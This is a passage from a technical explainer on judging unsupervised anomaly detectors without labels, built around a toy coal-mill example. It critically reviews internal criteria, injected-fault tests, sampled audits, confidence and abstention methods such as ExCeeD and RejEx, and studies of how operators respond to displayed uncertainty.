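Goix reduced each curve to the area under part of it, using values of α from 0.9 to 0.999 for Mass-Volume. Volumes are hard to estimate when there are many inputs, so for larger datasets he drew five inputs at random, calculated the criterion, and averaged over 50 draws. Calculated this way, the criterion cannot assess combinations of more than five inputs.

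He then tested whether the criteria could be used to pick the better of two detectors without labels. He compared three standard detectors in pairs on each of 12 labelled datasets, which gave 36 pairs. The detectors were an isolation forest, a one-class support vector machine and the local outlier factor. The support vector machine fits a boundary around the bulk of the data, and the local outlier factor compares how crowded the data are around a case with how crowded they are around its neighbours. The measures that used labels were AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on the quality of the alerts.

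| Labelled measure | Pairs | Excess-Mass agrees | Mass-Volume agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 36 | 78% | 75% |
| Precision-recall | 36 | 81% | 72% |
| Both, where they agree with each other | 33 | 82% | 76% |

Random guessing would agree with the labels half the time. Goix concluded that "we (almost) do not need labels" to evaluate detectors on continuous data.

The failures matter as much as the average, because a team without labels can't tell whether a criterion will fail on its dataset. Of the three detectors tested on a dataset named *wilt*, the local outlier factor had the highest AUC (0.70) and the one-class support vector machine the lowest (0.33, well below guessing). Excess-Mass ranked the three in the opposite order. Goix suspected that this happened because the anomalies formed a cluster close to the normal data instead of lying far from it.

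Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) reached a much less favourable result in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*. They built 297 models from eight types of detector with different settings, then used each criterion to pick one model for each of 39 labelled datasets. Neither Excess-Mass nor Mass-Volume did significantly better than picking at random. The models chosen by Excess-Mass were comparable to the 115th best model. An isolation forest with random settings was comparable to the 84th best, and using it didn't require training all 297 models.

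However, Ma and colleagues tested slightly different criteria from Goix's. They measured the length of a range of scores, whereas Goix measured the volume of a region of possible readings. Squaring every score changes the lengths but leaves the ranking and Goix's volumes unchanged. Their negative result is therefore weaker evidence against Goix's version than it seems. Goix's own test was much smaller, though. It used one configuration of each detector, and telling two quite different detectors apart is easier than finding the best of 297.

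Ma and colleagues point out that a program that gives each case a 0 or a 1 at random would do well on criteria that use the scores alone, because its scores form two tight, well-separated groups. IREOS, an index by Marques and Campello, avoids this flaw by checking whether the highest-scoring cases are easy to separate from the others in the original data. But it did no better than chance in the same test, and took more than 16 days on the largest dataset.

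Consensus methods, which rate each model by how much it agrees with the others, beat random choice but not the isolation forest. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since detectors that make the same assumption about anomalies will make the same mistakes.

*ASOI* (Mahmud, Farou and Lendák, 2026) proposes a newer criterion, the anomaly separation and overlap index. It rates a detector by how well the anomalous cases are separated from the normal ones and how much the two groups overlap. Without labels, the two groups can only be the ones the detector formed. A detector that flags only the mill's planned stops would produce two widely separated groups with hardly any overlap, even though every alert would be a false alarm.

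ELTE's *New Journal Publication* (2026), an announcement by the authors' university department, reports that the index correlates more strongly with measures such as the F1-score than commonly used internal criteria do, but it gives no figures. If those criteria correlate weakly, the index may still correlate too weakly to be useful for choosing a detector.

A good result on an internal criterion is evidence that the detector separates common readings from uncommon ones. It doesn't measure alert precision or missed anomalies, so it can't justify a decision about how much to rely on the detector.

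### Choosing settings without labels

A detector's performance can depend heavily on its settings, such as the number of neurons in an autoencoder. Developers of supervised detectors tune these settings on labelled data. In *AutoUAD* (ICLR 2025), Dai and Fan claim to tune unsupervised detectors effectively without any labelled anomalies.

Their best method, normalized pseudo discrepancy (NPD), holds back part of the training data and generates an equal number of artificial cases. Each input of an artificial case comes from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the real input, but the inputs vary independently of each other. In the toy mill, this breaks the link between coal feed and motor current. The detector scores both sets, and NPD compares the mean scores m and the variances v of the scores:

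NPD = (m_artificial − m_real)² / (2·(v_artificial + v_real))

Suppose one combination of settings gives the real cases a mean score of 2 and a variance of 1, and the artificial cases a mean of 6 and a variance of 3. NPD is then 16/8 = 2. If a second combination lowers the artificial mean to 4 and changes nothing else, NPD falls to 4/8 = 0.5, so the search favours the first. A search program repeats this calculation for hundreds of combinations, using earlier results to choose the next one.

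Dai and Fan tested NPD on 38 labelled datasets with four detectors, including two neural networks, Deep SVDD and DPAD. The table gives the average AUC in percent for each way of choosing the settings. The last column shows the result of using the labels to pick the best settings.

| Detector | Random | Default | Excess-Mass/Mass-Volume | NPD | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 74.7 | 78.7 | 71.4 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
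| Autoencoder | 81.9 | 81.5 | 83.1 | 83.6 | 84.9 |
| Deep SVDD | 74.5 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 80.2 |
| DPAD | 71.2 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 80.4 | 83.4 |

For the support vector machine and DPAD, NPD closed most of the gap between random settings and the best possible ones. It made no difference for Deep SVDD. The paper states that NPD also significantly outperformed the other methods on the autoencoder, but its own test showed no significant difference from the runner-up. In choosing one model from a pool of up to 2,667, NPD reached 83.5, against 78.1 for an isolation forest with default settings. The two consensus methods did worse than random choice this time. Dai and Fan explain that these methods choose poorly when most models in the pool are poor.

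They also argue that some earlier methods were unsupervised only in name. Meta-learning methods choose settings for a new dataset by learning from older datasets that have ground-truth labels. Those settings may be wrong if the older data don't closely resemble the new data. Other methods need to know the proportion of anomalies in advance, which the team usually wants to find out. Ma and colleagues gave one family of criteria this kind of information, the true number of anomalies in each dataset, and those criteria still did no better than random choice.

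Dai and Fan also used some supervision in their experiments, because they trained every detector on cases labelled normal. An archive of mill readings, by contrast, will contain some unrecorded faults. Such contamination may have only a modest effect. In Goix's test, agreement with the labels fell from 82% to 77% when anomalies stayed in the training data. But this result may not hold for NPD, which also relies on held-back training cases to represent normal running.

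Dai and Fan acknowledge that the model with the highest NPD was not always the best one. A team can reasonably use NPD to choose between settings, but it does not estimate how many faults the detector will catch, and it depends on artificial cases that may look nothing like a fault.

### Injected anomalies

A team can get such an estimate by planting faults in recorded data and counting how many the detector finds. In the mill, engineers might take 200 ordinary readings and replace the motor current in each with a value from a different hour. If the detector flags 180 of them, it catches about 90% of faults of this kind at its present threshold. The test also checks that the whole chain works, from sensor to alert, and it can reveal a blind spot, since a detector that misses a large, obvious planted fault will probably miss the real one.

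How well the 90% figure applies to real faults depends on how closely the planted faults resemble them. A slowly clogging mill may change several readings together over hours, whereas the engineers changed one reading instantly. People can only plant faults they have thought of, and a team that could list all its faults in advance would have less need for an unsupervised detector.

Testing a detector on artificial cases scattered at random relies on the same assumption as the Mass-Volume curve, that anomalies are equally likely anywhere. In the toy mill, the autoencoder's strip covers 7.84% of the square of possible readings, so it lets through about 7.84% of points scattered evenly over the square. The test just estimates the volume used in the curve.

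The best detector can depend on the kind of anomaly. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* summarises an earlier comparison of four detectors on original and artificial anomalies. Isolation forests and a nearest-neighbour method did best on global anomalies, which lie far from all other cases. The local outlier factor did best on local anomalies and on broken relationships between inputs. A team that tests detectors only on planted extreme values may therefore choose the wrong one for a fault like the mill's, where each reading stays within its limits.

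Researchers often use real cases as stand-ins for anomalies. They take a labelled set of pictures with ten classes, train a detector on nine of them, and treat the tenth as the anomaly. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) did this with each class in turn, using three detectors and three sets of pictures. It counted how often the AUC fell below 0.5, which means the detector rated the supposed anomalies as more normal than the normal pictures. It also measured leakage, the average share of a picture's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. With ten equal classes mixed at random, leakage would be 90%.

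| Picture set | Leakage (raw pixels) | AUC below 0.5 (raw pixels) | AUC below 0.5 (after compression by a neural network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 24% | 3% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76% | 43% | 50% |
| Imagenette | 78% | 43% | 50% |

When the tenth class lies in the middle of the other nine, its pictures get low scores and the odd pictures at the edges of the normal classes get high ones. Reversing the scores would fix the ranking for that class and ruin it for others. Ascárate and colleagues argue that a low score therefore has no consistent meaning, since nobody knows beforehand which kind of anomaly will turn up. A stronger detector might get every class above 0.5 on the benchmark, but it could do so by exploiting quirks of the benchmark's pictures.

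A class of ordinary photographs is an odd substitute for a machine fault, so the percentages don't apply to a mill. The check for leakage does apply in a limited way. It requires labels, and a team that plants faults has them because it knows which cases it altered. If most of the nearest neighbours of the planted faults are ordinary readings, the test mainly measures how much the planted faults overlap with ordinary readings.

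### What unlabelled data cannot show

All of these methods assume something about what anomalies look like. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) lists several assumptions for the internal criteria: anomalies are easy to separate from other cases, lie in the tail of the distribution, or form their own cluster. NPD adds the assumption that anomalies resemble independent draws from bell curves.

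Judging a detector without labels requires an assumption, whatever criterion is used. Suppose a month of mill data contains 1,000 cases, of which 20 lie far from the rest, and the detector flags exactly those 20. They might all be blockages, with no other faults that month. Or they might all be planned stops, with five real faults among the ordinary readings. The data and the scores are identical in both scenarios, so any criterion calculated from them has the same value, yet alert precision is 100% in the first scenario and zero in the second.

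Perhaps a team could settle for a more modest answer, namely whether the data contain any anomalies at all. Klüttermann and Müller (2025), in *Rare anomalies require large datasets*, investigated how much data this takes. They trained five types of detector on clean artificial data, then scored a second set in which a share ν of the cases was anomalous. Standard statistical tests checked whether the scores in the two sets differed. After more than three million tests, they found that the second set needed about

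N ≥ α / ν²

cases for a 50% chance of showing that anomalies were present. The constant α depends on the detector, and ranged from about 2 for the best to about 30 for the worst.

The formula contains a square because of chance variation. Even without anomalies, the number of high scores among N cases varies by an amount that grows roughly with √N. The anomalies add at most ν·N high scores, so they stand out only when ν·N exceeds some multiple of √N. This means that N must exceed a constant divided by ν².

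| Share of anomalies | Cases needed if α = 1 | Cases needed if α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

With 10 relevant events among 10,000 cases a day, the share is 0.1%. Even at α = 1, the team would need 100 days of data for a 50% chance of establishing that there are any relevant events, and at α = 10 it would need 1,000 days. The method also requires a reference set known to be clean. The tests detect only that two sets of scores differ, so a delivery of different coal could produce the same result as a fault.

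Judging a detector takes far fewer cases if someone finds out what happened in each one. If 0.1% of all cases are relevant events, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one, but someone has to investigate all 3,000.

### Sampled audits

In a sampled audit, people establish the ground truth for randomly chosen cases. The team's resources limit how many cases they can label. The audit requires no assumption about what anomalies look like, as long as the reviewers can recognise a relevant event.

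Alerts are the easier part. Suppose reviewers investigate 100 random alerts and find that 8 are real. The best estimate of alert precision is 8%, but another 100 alerts would probably give a somewhat different number. For a share p found in a sample of n, a standard 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If 8 of 100 reviewed alerts are real, the 95% confidence interval for the detector's precision runs from about 4% to 15%, so operators may have to check between 7 and 24 alerts for each real event. Reviewing 400 alerts and finding 32 real ones would narrow the interval to about 6% to 11%, so halving its width takes about four times as many reviews.

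The formula assumes that the alerts are independent, which they often aren't. At the supercomputing centre in Illinois, nearly all the alerts about successful attacks came from a single attack. A team should therefore group alerts that share a cause and sample the groups, drawn from several weeks instead of a single day.

Some alerts will remain unexplained, as almost a quarter did in Illinois. If 8 of the 100 sampled alerts are real and the reviewers cannot resolve 24, precision in the sample is between 8% and 32%, before allowing for sampling error. Leaving out the unresolved alerts would give a figure of 11%, but would require assuming that they are real as often as the others.

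Misses are much harder to bound. If reviewers investigate n random cases that raised no alert and find no relevant event, the upper 95% limit for the share of unflagged cases that are misses is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows because, if that share were q, the chance of finding no misses in n reviews would be (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−qn), which falls to 5% when qn is about 3. With 300 reviews, the limit is about 1%.

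In the example of 10,000 cases a day, about 9,890 raise no alert. A 1% limit on the rate of events among those cases allows up to 99 missed events a day, while the detector catches 9. The audit therefore leaves open the possibility that the detector misses more than nine in ten events.

The smaller audit is still worth doing because it will usually expose a terrible detector. If the detector catches only 9 of 90 events a day, it misses 81, which make up 0.8% of the unflagged cases. Reviewing 300 unflagged cases then gives about a 92% chance of finding at least one missed event.

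To show that the detector catches nine in ten events, the team would have to bound the misses at about one a day, or 0.01% of the unflagged cases. That takes about 30,000 reviews that find no missed events, or 2,500 hours at five minutes each. A detector that misses one event in ten would still fail this audit about 95% of the time, because 30,000 reviews would find three misses on average. To have an even chance of passing, it would have to miss only about one event in forty.

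Teams can reduce the work by reviewing a larger share of the cases where they expect misses, such as those just below the threshold. They might review one in 10 of these and one in 100 of the remaining unflagged cases, then count each miss in the first group as 10 and each miss in the second as 100. This gives an unbiased estimate wherever the misses are, but it saves effort only if the detector gives most missed events fairly high scores. If the team stops sampling low-scoring cases, it must again assume that the detector's ranking is right.

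Reviewers also need more information than the detector had. If they look at the same screen as the operator and see every sensor within its limits, they will label a hidden fault as normal, and the audit will count the detector's mistake as a correct result. For the mill, reviewers might need an inspection or a repair record. They shouldn't see the anomaly score, because knowing that a case raised no alert could make them less thorough.

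An audit describes the period from which the team drew its sample, so the precision and the miss limit may no longer hold after a change of coal, sensors or threshold. Both are also averages, so they don't show how confident an operator should be in a particular alert, or whether the detector raised a correct alert for the right reason.

An easier but rougher way to check for misses is to use events discovered by other means, such as breakdowns and customer complaints. In Illinois, the monitor caught 7 of 11 known attacks, which gives a Wilson interval of about 35% to 85% for the share caught. This interval doesn't account for attacks that nobody noticed.

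## Telling the operator how sure the detector is

An audit can show that 8% of a detector's alerts are real, but the operator has to decide about one alert at a time. Many displays therefore put a number next to each alert. It may be the anomaly score, a probability calculated from that score, or a measure of the detector's confidence.

### Why a score is not a probability

In the temperature example, the isolation forest gave the reading of 95 degrees a score of 0.74. The score only reflects how easy the reading is to isolate, but an operator can easily take it for a 74% chance that something is wrong. It fell to 0.60 when a second hot reading joined the data, although a second hot reading makes overheating more likely, if anything. An autoencoder's score of 800 is clearly not a probability, but the operator still can't tell whether 800 is twice as worrying as 400.

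A detector's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often relevant events occur. For example, about 30% of the cases it rates at 30% should be relevant events. Checking this requires ground truth. Calibrated probabilities aren't necessarily useful, however. If 0.1% of cases are relevant events, a display that shows "0.1%" for every case is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help operators choose which cases to check.

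Engineers can easily calculate a case's rank without labels, and "more unusual than 99% of ordinary cases" is true of any case above the matching threshold. But in the earlier example with 10,000 cases a day, only 8% of the alerts above that threshold were real faults. An operator who reads the 99% as the chance of a fault commits the base-rate fallacy.

Some methods convert scores into "outlier probabilities" without labels. Röchner, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores*, examine a common one, Gaussian scaling, which fits a bell curve to all the scores:

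probability = max(0, erf((s − μ) / (σ√2)))

Here s is the case's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. The error function, erf, gives the share of a bell curve that lies within a certain distance of its centre. A score one standard deviation above the mean becomes an outlier probability of 68%, and a score two above becomes 95%. If a mill runs for a month without a fault and its scores follow a bell curve, about one case in six will still get an outlier probability of 68% or more.

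Röchner and colleagues address the opposite error, in which anomalies get probabilities that are too low. Real anomalies have very high scores, which raise both the mean and the standard deviation and so make the anomalies look less extreme. Suppose 95 ordinary cases have scores around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 5 anomalies have scores of 10. The mean of all 100 scores is 1.45 and the standard deviation is 2.02, so a new case with a score of 3 gets only a 56% probability of being an anomaly, although it is four standard deviations above the mean of the ordinary cases. They replace the mean and standard deviation with estimates that extreme values barely affect, such as the median, which raises the new case's probability to more than 99.9%.

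Tests of variants of this correction on 21 datasets with 11 detectors showed that it can improve the probabilities assigned to true outliers. In the dataset shown in detail, it made the probabilities for ordinary cases slightly worse. With either version, the result depends only on the scores, so a planned stop and a breakdown with equal scores get equal probabilities.

### How ExCeeD calculates confidence

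*Quantifying the Confidence of Anomaly Detectors in Their Example-Wise Predictions* (Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis, 2020) introduces ExCeeD, a method that gives a confidence value for each of a detector's decisions to raise an alert or not. The alert threshold depends on the training data, so training on a different month might have reversed the decision for a case near the threshold. ExCeeD estimates the probability that the decision would stay the same if the training data were different.

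The calculation starts with the rank of the case. If its score is at least as high as t of the n training scores, then the estimated probability that a new training score would be no higher is

p = (t + 1) / (n + 2)

The added 1 and 2 come from assuming beforehand that all values of p are equally likely. They keep the estimate from reaching 0 or 1, which a limited sample could not justify.

The engineers must also assume what share of the training cases is anomalous. If that share corresponds to k cases, they set the threshold at the k-th highest training score. ExCeeD then imagines drawing n new training scores. The case will raise an alert if at least n − k + 1 of them are no higher than its own score, which has the probability

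P(alert) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = n − k + 1 to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i scores out of n. The confidence is P(alert) if the detector has raised an alert, and 1 − P(alert) if it hasn't.

Suppose there are 100 training cases and 10% are assumed to be anomalies, so the threshold is the tenth highest score. If a new training sample were drawn, a case would raise an alert if at least 91 of the 100 new scores were no higher than its own. A case that outscores 90 training cases has p = 91/102 = 0.892, and the sum gives P(alert) = 0.35. Its score is just below the ten highest, so it raises no alert, and the confidence in that verdict is 65%. A case that outscores 97 has p = 98/102 = 0.961 and raises an alert with a confidence of 99.4%.

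### A stable verdict can be wrong

The 99.4% means that the detector would almost certainly raise the same alert after training on another sample, not that the mill has a 99.4% chance of a fault. The two are different because changing the assumed share of anomalies can reverse the detector's decision and leave its confidence almost as high.

| Training cases outscored | Assumed share of anomalies | Verdict | Confidence |
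|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 10% | No alert | 65% |
| 97 of 100 | 10% | Alert | 99% |
| 97 of 100 | 1% | No alert | 98% |

Perini and colleagues note that the share of anomalies may come from domain knowledge, such as past anomaly rates, or from partly labelled data. A team with neither must guess, and the detector's confidence does not reflect the uncertainty in that guess.

They also call p the "outlier probability", which is easy to misread. p averages about 50% over the training cases, even when the engineers assume that only 10% are anomalous, whereas a calibrated probability would average 10%.

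More training data doesn't solve this problem. Perini and colleagues prove that as the training set grows, P(alert) approaches 1 for cases above the threshold and 0 for cases below it. The detector's confidence therefore approaches 100% for nearly all its verdicts, including the wrong ones. When the station stops a mill for maintenance, the readings are so far from normal running that any training sample would lead to an alert, so the operator sees a false alarm with a confidence near 100%.

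If the training data contain no anomalies, the confidence can instead be misleadingly low. The engineers then set the threshold at the highest training score, and a case that outscores all n training cases gets a confidence of ((n + 1)/(n + 2))ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. ExCeeD counts how many training scores a case exceeds but doesn't measure by how much, so a reading slightly above the old maximum gets the same confidence of about 37% as a reading from a burning mill.

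Perini and colleagues tested ExCeeD on 21 labelled datasets with three detectors, which gave 63 experiments. They retrained each detector on 1,000 random subsets of the training data and counted how often each test case got the same verdict. ExCeeD predicted these frequencies with an average squared error of 0.020, compared with 0.027 for a simple rule that treated every verdict as completely stable. ExCeeD beat this rule in 52 of the 63 experiments. The small difference in error suggests that most verdicts are stable, so the confidence is mainly informative near the threshold.

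### Letting the detector abstain

A detector can also decline to give a verdict on uncertain cases and pass them to a person. With labels, engineers could choose how uncertain a case must be by checking which choice leads to the fewest costly errors. Perini and Davis (2023), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection*, propose a fixed rule instead. Their method, RejEx, takes P(alert) from ExCeeD and calculates the margin between the two possible verdicts:

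M = |2·P(alert) − 1|

The detector abstains if M ≤ 1 − 2e^(−T), where T is a constant of at least 4, so it gives a verdict only if the estimated chance of a reversal is below e^(−T). For T = 4 that limit is 1.8%. In the example with 100 training cases, the detector therefore raises an alert for the case that outscores 97 of them and abstains on the case that outscores 90.

Perini and Davis used T = 32 in their experiments and wrote that the choice has little effect. That setting requires the chance of a reversal to be below one in 79 trillion. With 100 training cases and an assumed 10% of anomalies, no case can score high enough to meet this requirement, so the detector never raises an alert and abstains instead.

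The same thing happens with a larger dataset if anomalies are rare. Suppose engineers train on one day of 10,000 cases and assume 0.1% are anomalous. At T = 4, the detector will raise about 4 alerts a day and abstain on about 13 cases, while at T = 32 it will raise none and abstain on about 55. Anomalies make up more than 2% of the cases in 31 of the 34 datasets Perini and Davis used, so their experiments mostly didn't test this situation. Training on ten days of data would let the detector raise alerts for the most extreme cases again.

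RejEx estimates from the training scores how often the detector will abstain, and gives an upper limit on that rate that holds with high probability. A team can use these figures to plan how many people it needs. In the experiments, the estimates nearly matched the real rates for most datasets, with the largest gaps in small ones. The estimates depend on new cases resembling the training data, so they may fail after a change of coal or sensors.

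The other guarantee is an upper limit on the expected cost per case:

cost ≤ min(γ, N)·(cost of a miss) + L·(cost of a false alarm) + R·(cost of an abstention)

Here γ is the share of anomalies, and N, L and R are the shares of cases in which the detector raises no alert, raises an alert and abstains, respectively. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every alert is false and the detector misses as many anomalies as possible. If N is at least γ, the limit can't be lower than γ times the cost of a miss, which is what the cost would be with the detector switched off. The guarantee therefore limits the harm from a bad detector but can't show that a detector is worth having.

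The measured costs are more encouraging. Perini and Davis compared RejEx with seven alternatives, using 12 detectors on the 34 datasets. In the main comparison, a miss and a false alarm each cost 1 and an abstention cost γ. RejEx had the lowest average cost for 9 of the 12 detectors. On average, RejEx cost 19% less than never abstaining, and the detectors abstained on 12.9% of cases. Using labels to choose the rule would have reduced the cost by only about another 0.6%.

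These savings assume a fixed cost for each abstention and no further errors once a person takes over. An analyst who can look up a customer's history may make almost no errors, but the mill operator, who sees every sensor within its limits, may have no better basis for a decision than the detector had. Abstaining also doesn't help with planned stops, because RejEx abstains when scores are near the threshold and planned stops score far above it.

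In *Operational, Uncertainty-Aware, and Reliable Anomaly Detection*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, Perini (2024) proposes letting a detector answer "I don't know" to increase users' trust. The experiments on RejEx measured costs on labelled data and involved no users, so they can't show whether abstaining increases trust.

### How people respond to displayed uncertainty

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, tested whether a picture of a model's uncertainty calibrates trust. The picture, made with a method called Unsupervised DeepView, is a map of the whole dataset that marks where the model is uncertain and shows sample images labelled "certain" or "uncertain". Despite the method's name, the models in the study were supervised classifiers of handwritten digits.

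The researchers recruited participants online and analysed 196 of 265 records. Participants imagined that they ran a company and were judging competing models. One group of 96 saw only accuracy figures, and another group of 100 also saw the pictures. Everyone first rated two models from 1 (most trust) to 6 (least trust). The model with 90% validation accuracy was rated 2.37 and the one with 80% was rated 2.95, so participants could use plain percentages to tell the models apart.

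The picture group then compared two models with equal accuracy. One had fewer uncertain points on its map, and its "uncertain" labels were on badly written digits, where uncertainty makes sense. The other had more uncertain points, and its labels were in the wrong places. Participants trusted the first model more, with an average rating of 2.91 against 3.51, a statistically significant difference. Newen and colleagues concluded that the method supports trust calibration.

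This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the better model also looked more certain. Of the 85 participants who explained their choice, 36 relied on the number of certain or uncertain points, and 29 on whether the labels made sense. Someone who counts uncertain points would also prefer an overconfident model that wrongly reports few of them. To tell whether participants preferred the model because it was better or because it looked more certain, the study would have needed a good model that reports a lot of uncertainty and a bad one that reports little.

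The pictures also had no clear advantage over the accuracy figures alone. The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the explanation or on the questionnaire's trust items. Mistrust was slightly higher in the picture group. Newen and colleagues call this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.070 is above their cut-off of 0.05. For unsupervised detectors, the study suggests that a map of uncertainty can influence which detector a team prefers. Participants didn't handle any alerts, so the study can't show how operators would act on one.

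People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence display if they get enough feedback. In an experiment by Li and Steyvers (*Learning to Trust*, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether a simulated AI system had correctly named the most common colour among moving dots. The colours were equally common, so participants could only go by the system's stated confidence. The system was right half the time, and participants learned after each judgement whether they had been right.

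| Stated confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People adjusted well when the confidence was too high or too low. When it was reversed, 44% of participants still failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials. An unsupervised detector could produce a reversed signal if its most confident alerts are mostly planned stops and real faults lie closer to the threshold. Operators would have more trouble noticing this than the participants did, because they rarely find out immediately, if at all, whether an alert was right.

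Even a calibrated confidence score may not lead to the right decision. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI systems, found an effect of explanations, but confidence did not strongly predict when people switched answers. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), people made better decisions after the researchers adjusted a calibrated model's probabilities using prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities when they choose.

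### Matching confidence to the cost of errors

A probability of 20% sounds low, but it may be high enough to justify a check if a miss would be expensive. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose that a security operations centre should display calibrated confidence together with a recommendation based on these costs. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Escalating it for investigation has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalating is therefore at least as good when

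p ≥ (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the break-even point is 1/11, or about 9%.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea on a public set of labelled network traffic with two supervised classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest. No analysts took part. Instead, they used a fixed rule for each display to simulate how an analyst would respond. The simulated analyst escalated at a probability of 50% or more when shown only a label, and at 70% or more when shown raw confidence. With the proposed display, it followed the recommendation and escalated at 9% or more.

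| Classifier | Simulated display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Label only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Proposed | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Label only | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw confidence | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
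| Random forest | Proposed | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The proposed display performs better largely because the simulated analyst escalates far more alerts. That is right when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but a team could get much the same result by lowering the threshold and keeping its existing display. The proposal also includes a safety rule that escalates highly uncertain alerts, those between 45% and 55%, but the rule has no effect because these alerts are already above the 9% break-even point.

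Chowdhury and Tanvir also describe a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners. Parts of the description read as if they had already recruited participants, but they state that they left the study to future work because of limited resources and ethics approval. They report no results, so it is unknown whether analysts would follow the recommendations. The cost formula applies to any detector, but an unsupervised detector has no calibrated probability to put into it.

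### Choosing what to display

The raw score is useful for sorting alerts, and engineers need it to adjust the threshold. Operators have little use for its exact value. If the screen must show it, a label such as "unusualness" is safer than a percentage sign.

A confidence score from ExCeeD is also more useful to engineers, who can use it to find predictions that depend on the choice of training data. The experiments support it as an estimate of stability, but none tested whether it helps operators. An operator's screen should at least replace the bare word "confidence" with an explanation of the number, such as "would probably raise an alert after retraining too".

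A few broad bands based on audited alerts are probably better for most operators. Suppose the team sorts alerts into two bands by score and investigates 100 random alerts from each. If 30 are real in the upper band and 8 in the lower, the screen can show "about 3 in 10 alerts like this were real" or "about 1 in 12". The 95% intervals are 22% to 40% for the upper band and 4% to 15% for the lower. If a miss is ten times as bad as a wasted check, an alert is worth checking when its chance of being real is above about 9%. Upper-band alerts are clearly worth checking, but the lower band's interval includes 9%, so the team needs to audit more of those alerts before it can set a rule for them.

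No study has tested such bands with an unsupervised detector, but alarm experiments by Bliss and colleagues and by Manzey and colleagues offer indirect evidence. Participants adjusted their responses to the share of alarms that were true. Many matched the odds, responding to about the same share of alarms as were true, and an operator who did this would check only about 3 in 10 upper-band alerts. The screen should therefore show the recommended action along with the odds.

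Abstention reduced costs in tests on labelled data, but it makes sense only if someone can get information about the case that the detector didn't have. At the power station, an "uncertain" result could mean that a colleague inspects the mill on the next round. If nobody has time to go, the operator just gets another alert, labelled "uncertain".

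## Choosing an explanation and checking that it is faithful

A score or a probability can help an operator decide whether to look into an alert, but it doesn't show where to look. In the toy mill, coal feed and motor current normally stay nearly equal, and the autoencoder raises an alert when they differ by more than 4. Suppose they read 40 and 80. The table gives an example of each main kind of explanation for this alert.

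| Explanation | What the screen might show | Operator's question |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error per input | Coal feed 50%, motor current 50% | Which readings did the detector fail to rebuild? |
| SHAP on the rebuilt values | High motor current raised the expected coal feed by 10 | Why did the detector expect another value? |
| Integrated Gradients | Compared with a normal case of 60 and 60, each reading adds 400 to the score | How does this case differ from a normal one? |
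| Counterfactual | No alert if motor current were 44 | What would have to be different? |
| Similar past cases | Two of the three most similar alerts were planned stops | Have we seen this before? |
| Surrogate rule | Alerts when feed and current differ by more than 4 | What does this detector flag in general? |
| Text from a language model | "The motor draws more current than the feed explains. Check for clogging." | What might be wrong? |

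The first three are feature attributions, which divide the anomaly score, or a value used to compute it, among the inputs. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the detector's output, but a faithful explanation can still send the operator to the wrong part of the machine.

### Reconstruction error per input

An autoencoder produces the simplest attribution at no extra cost, because its score is a sum with one term for each input. If x is a reading and x′ its rebuilt value, input i has the share

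share of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / Σ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²

Engineers usually standardise the errors first, dividing each by that sensor's typical error, so that sensors measured on large scales don't dominate. Suppose four sensors have these standardised errors.

| Sensor | Error | Squared error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 63% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 35% |

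An operator would probably inspect sensor 3, but a fault in sensor 4 can produce exactly this pattern. Suppose sensors 3 and 4 give nearly equal readings in normal running, so the network compresses them into one number, (3 × sensor 3 + 4 × sensor 4) / 7. It then uses that number as its reconstruction of both readings. Training could easily end with weights like these, because equal weights would reduce the squared error in normal running by only about 2%.

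Both sensors should now read 0, but a fault pushes sensor 4 up to 3.5. The network stores (0 + 14) / 7 = 2 and rebuilds both readings as 2. The healthy sensor 3 gets an error of 2.0 and the faulty sensor 4 only 1.5, because the network spreads the disturbance to the correlated sensor.

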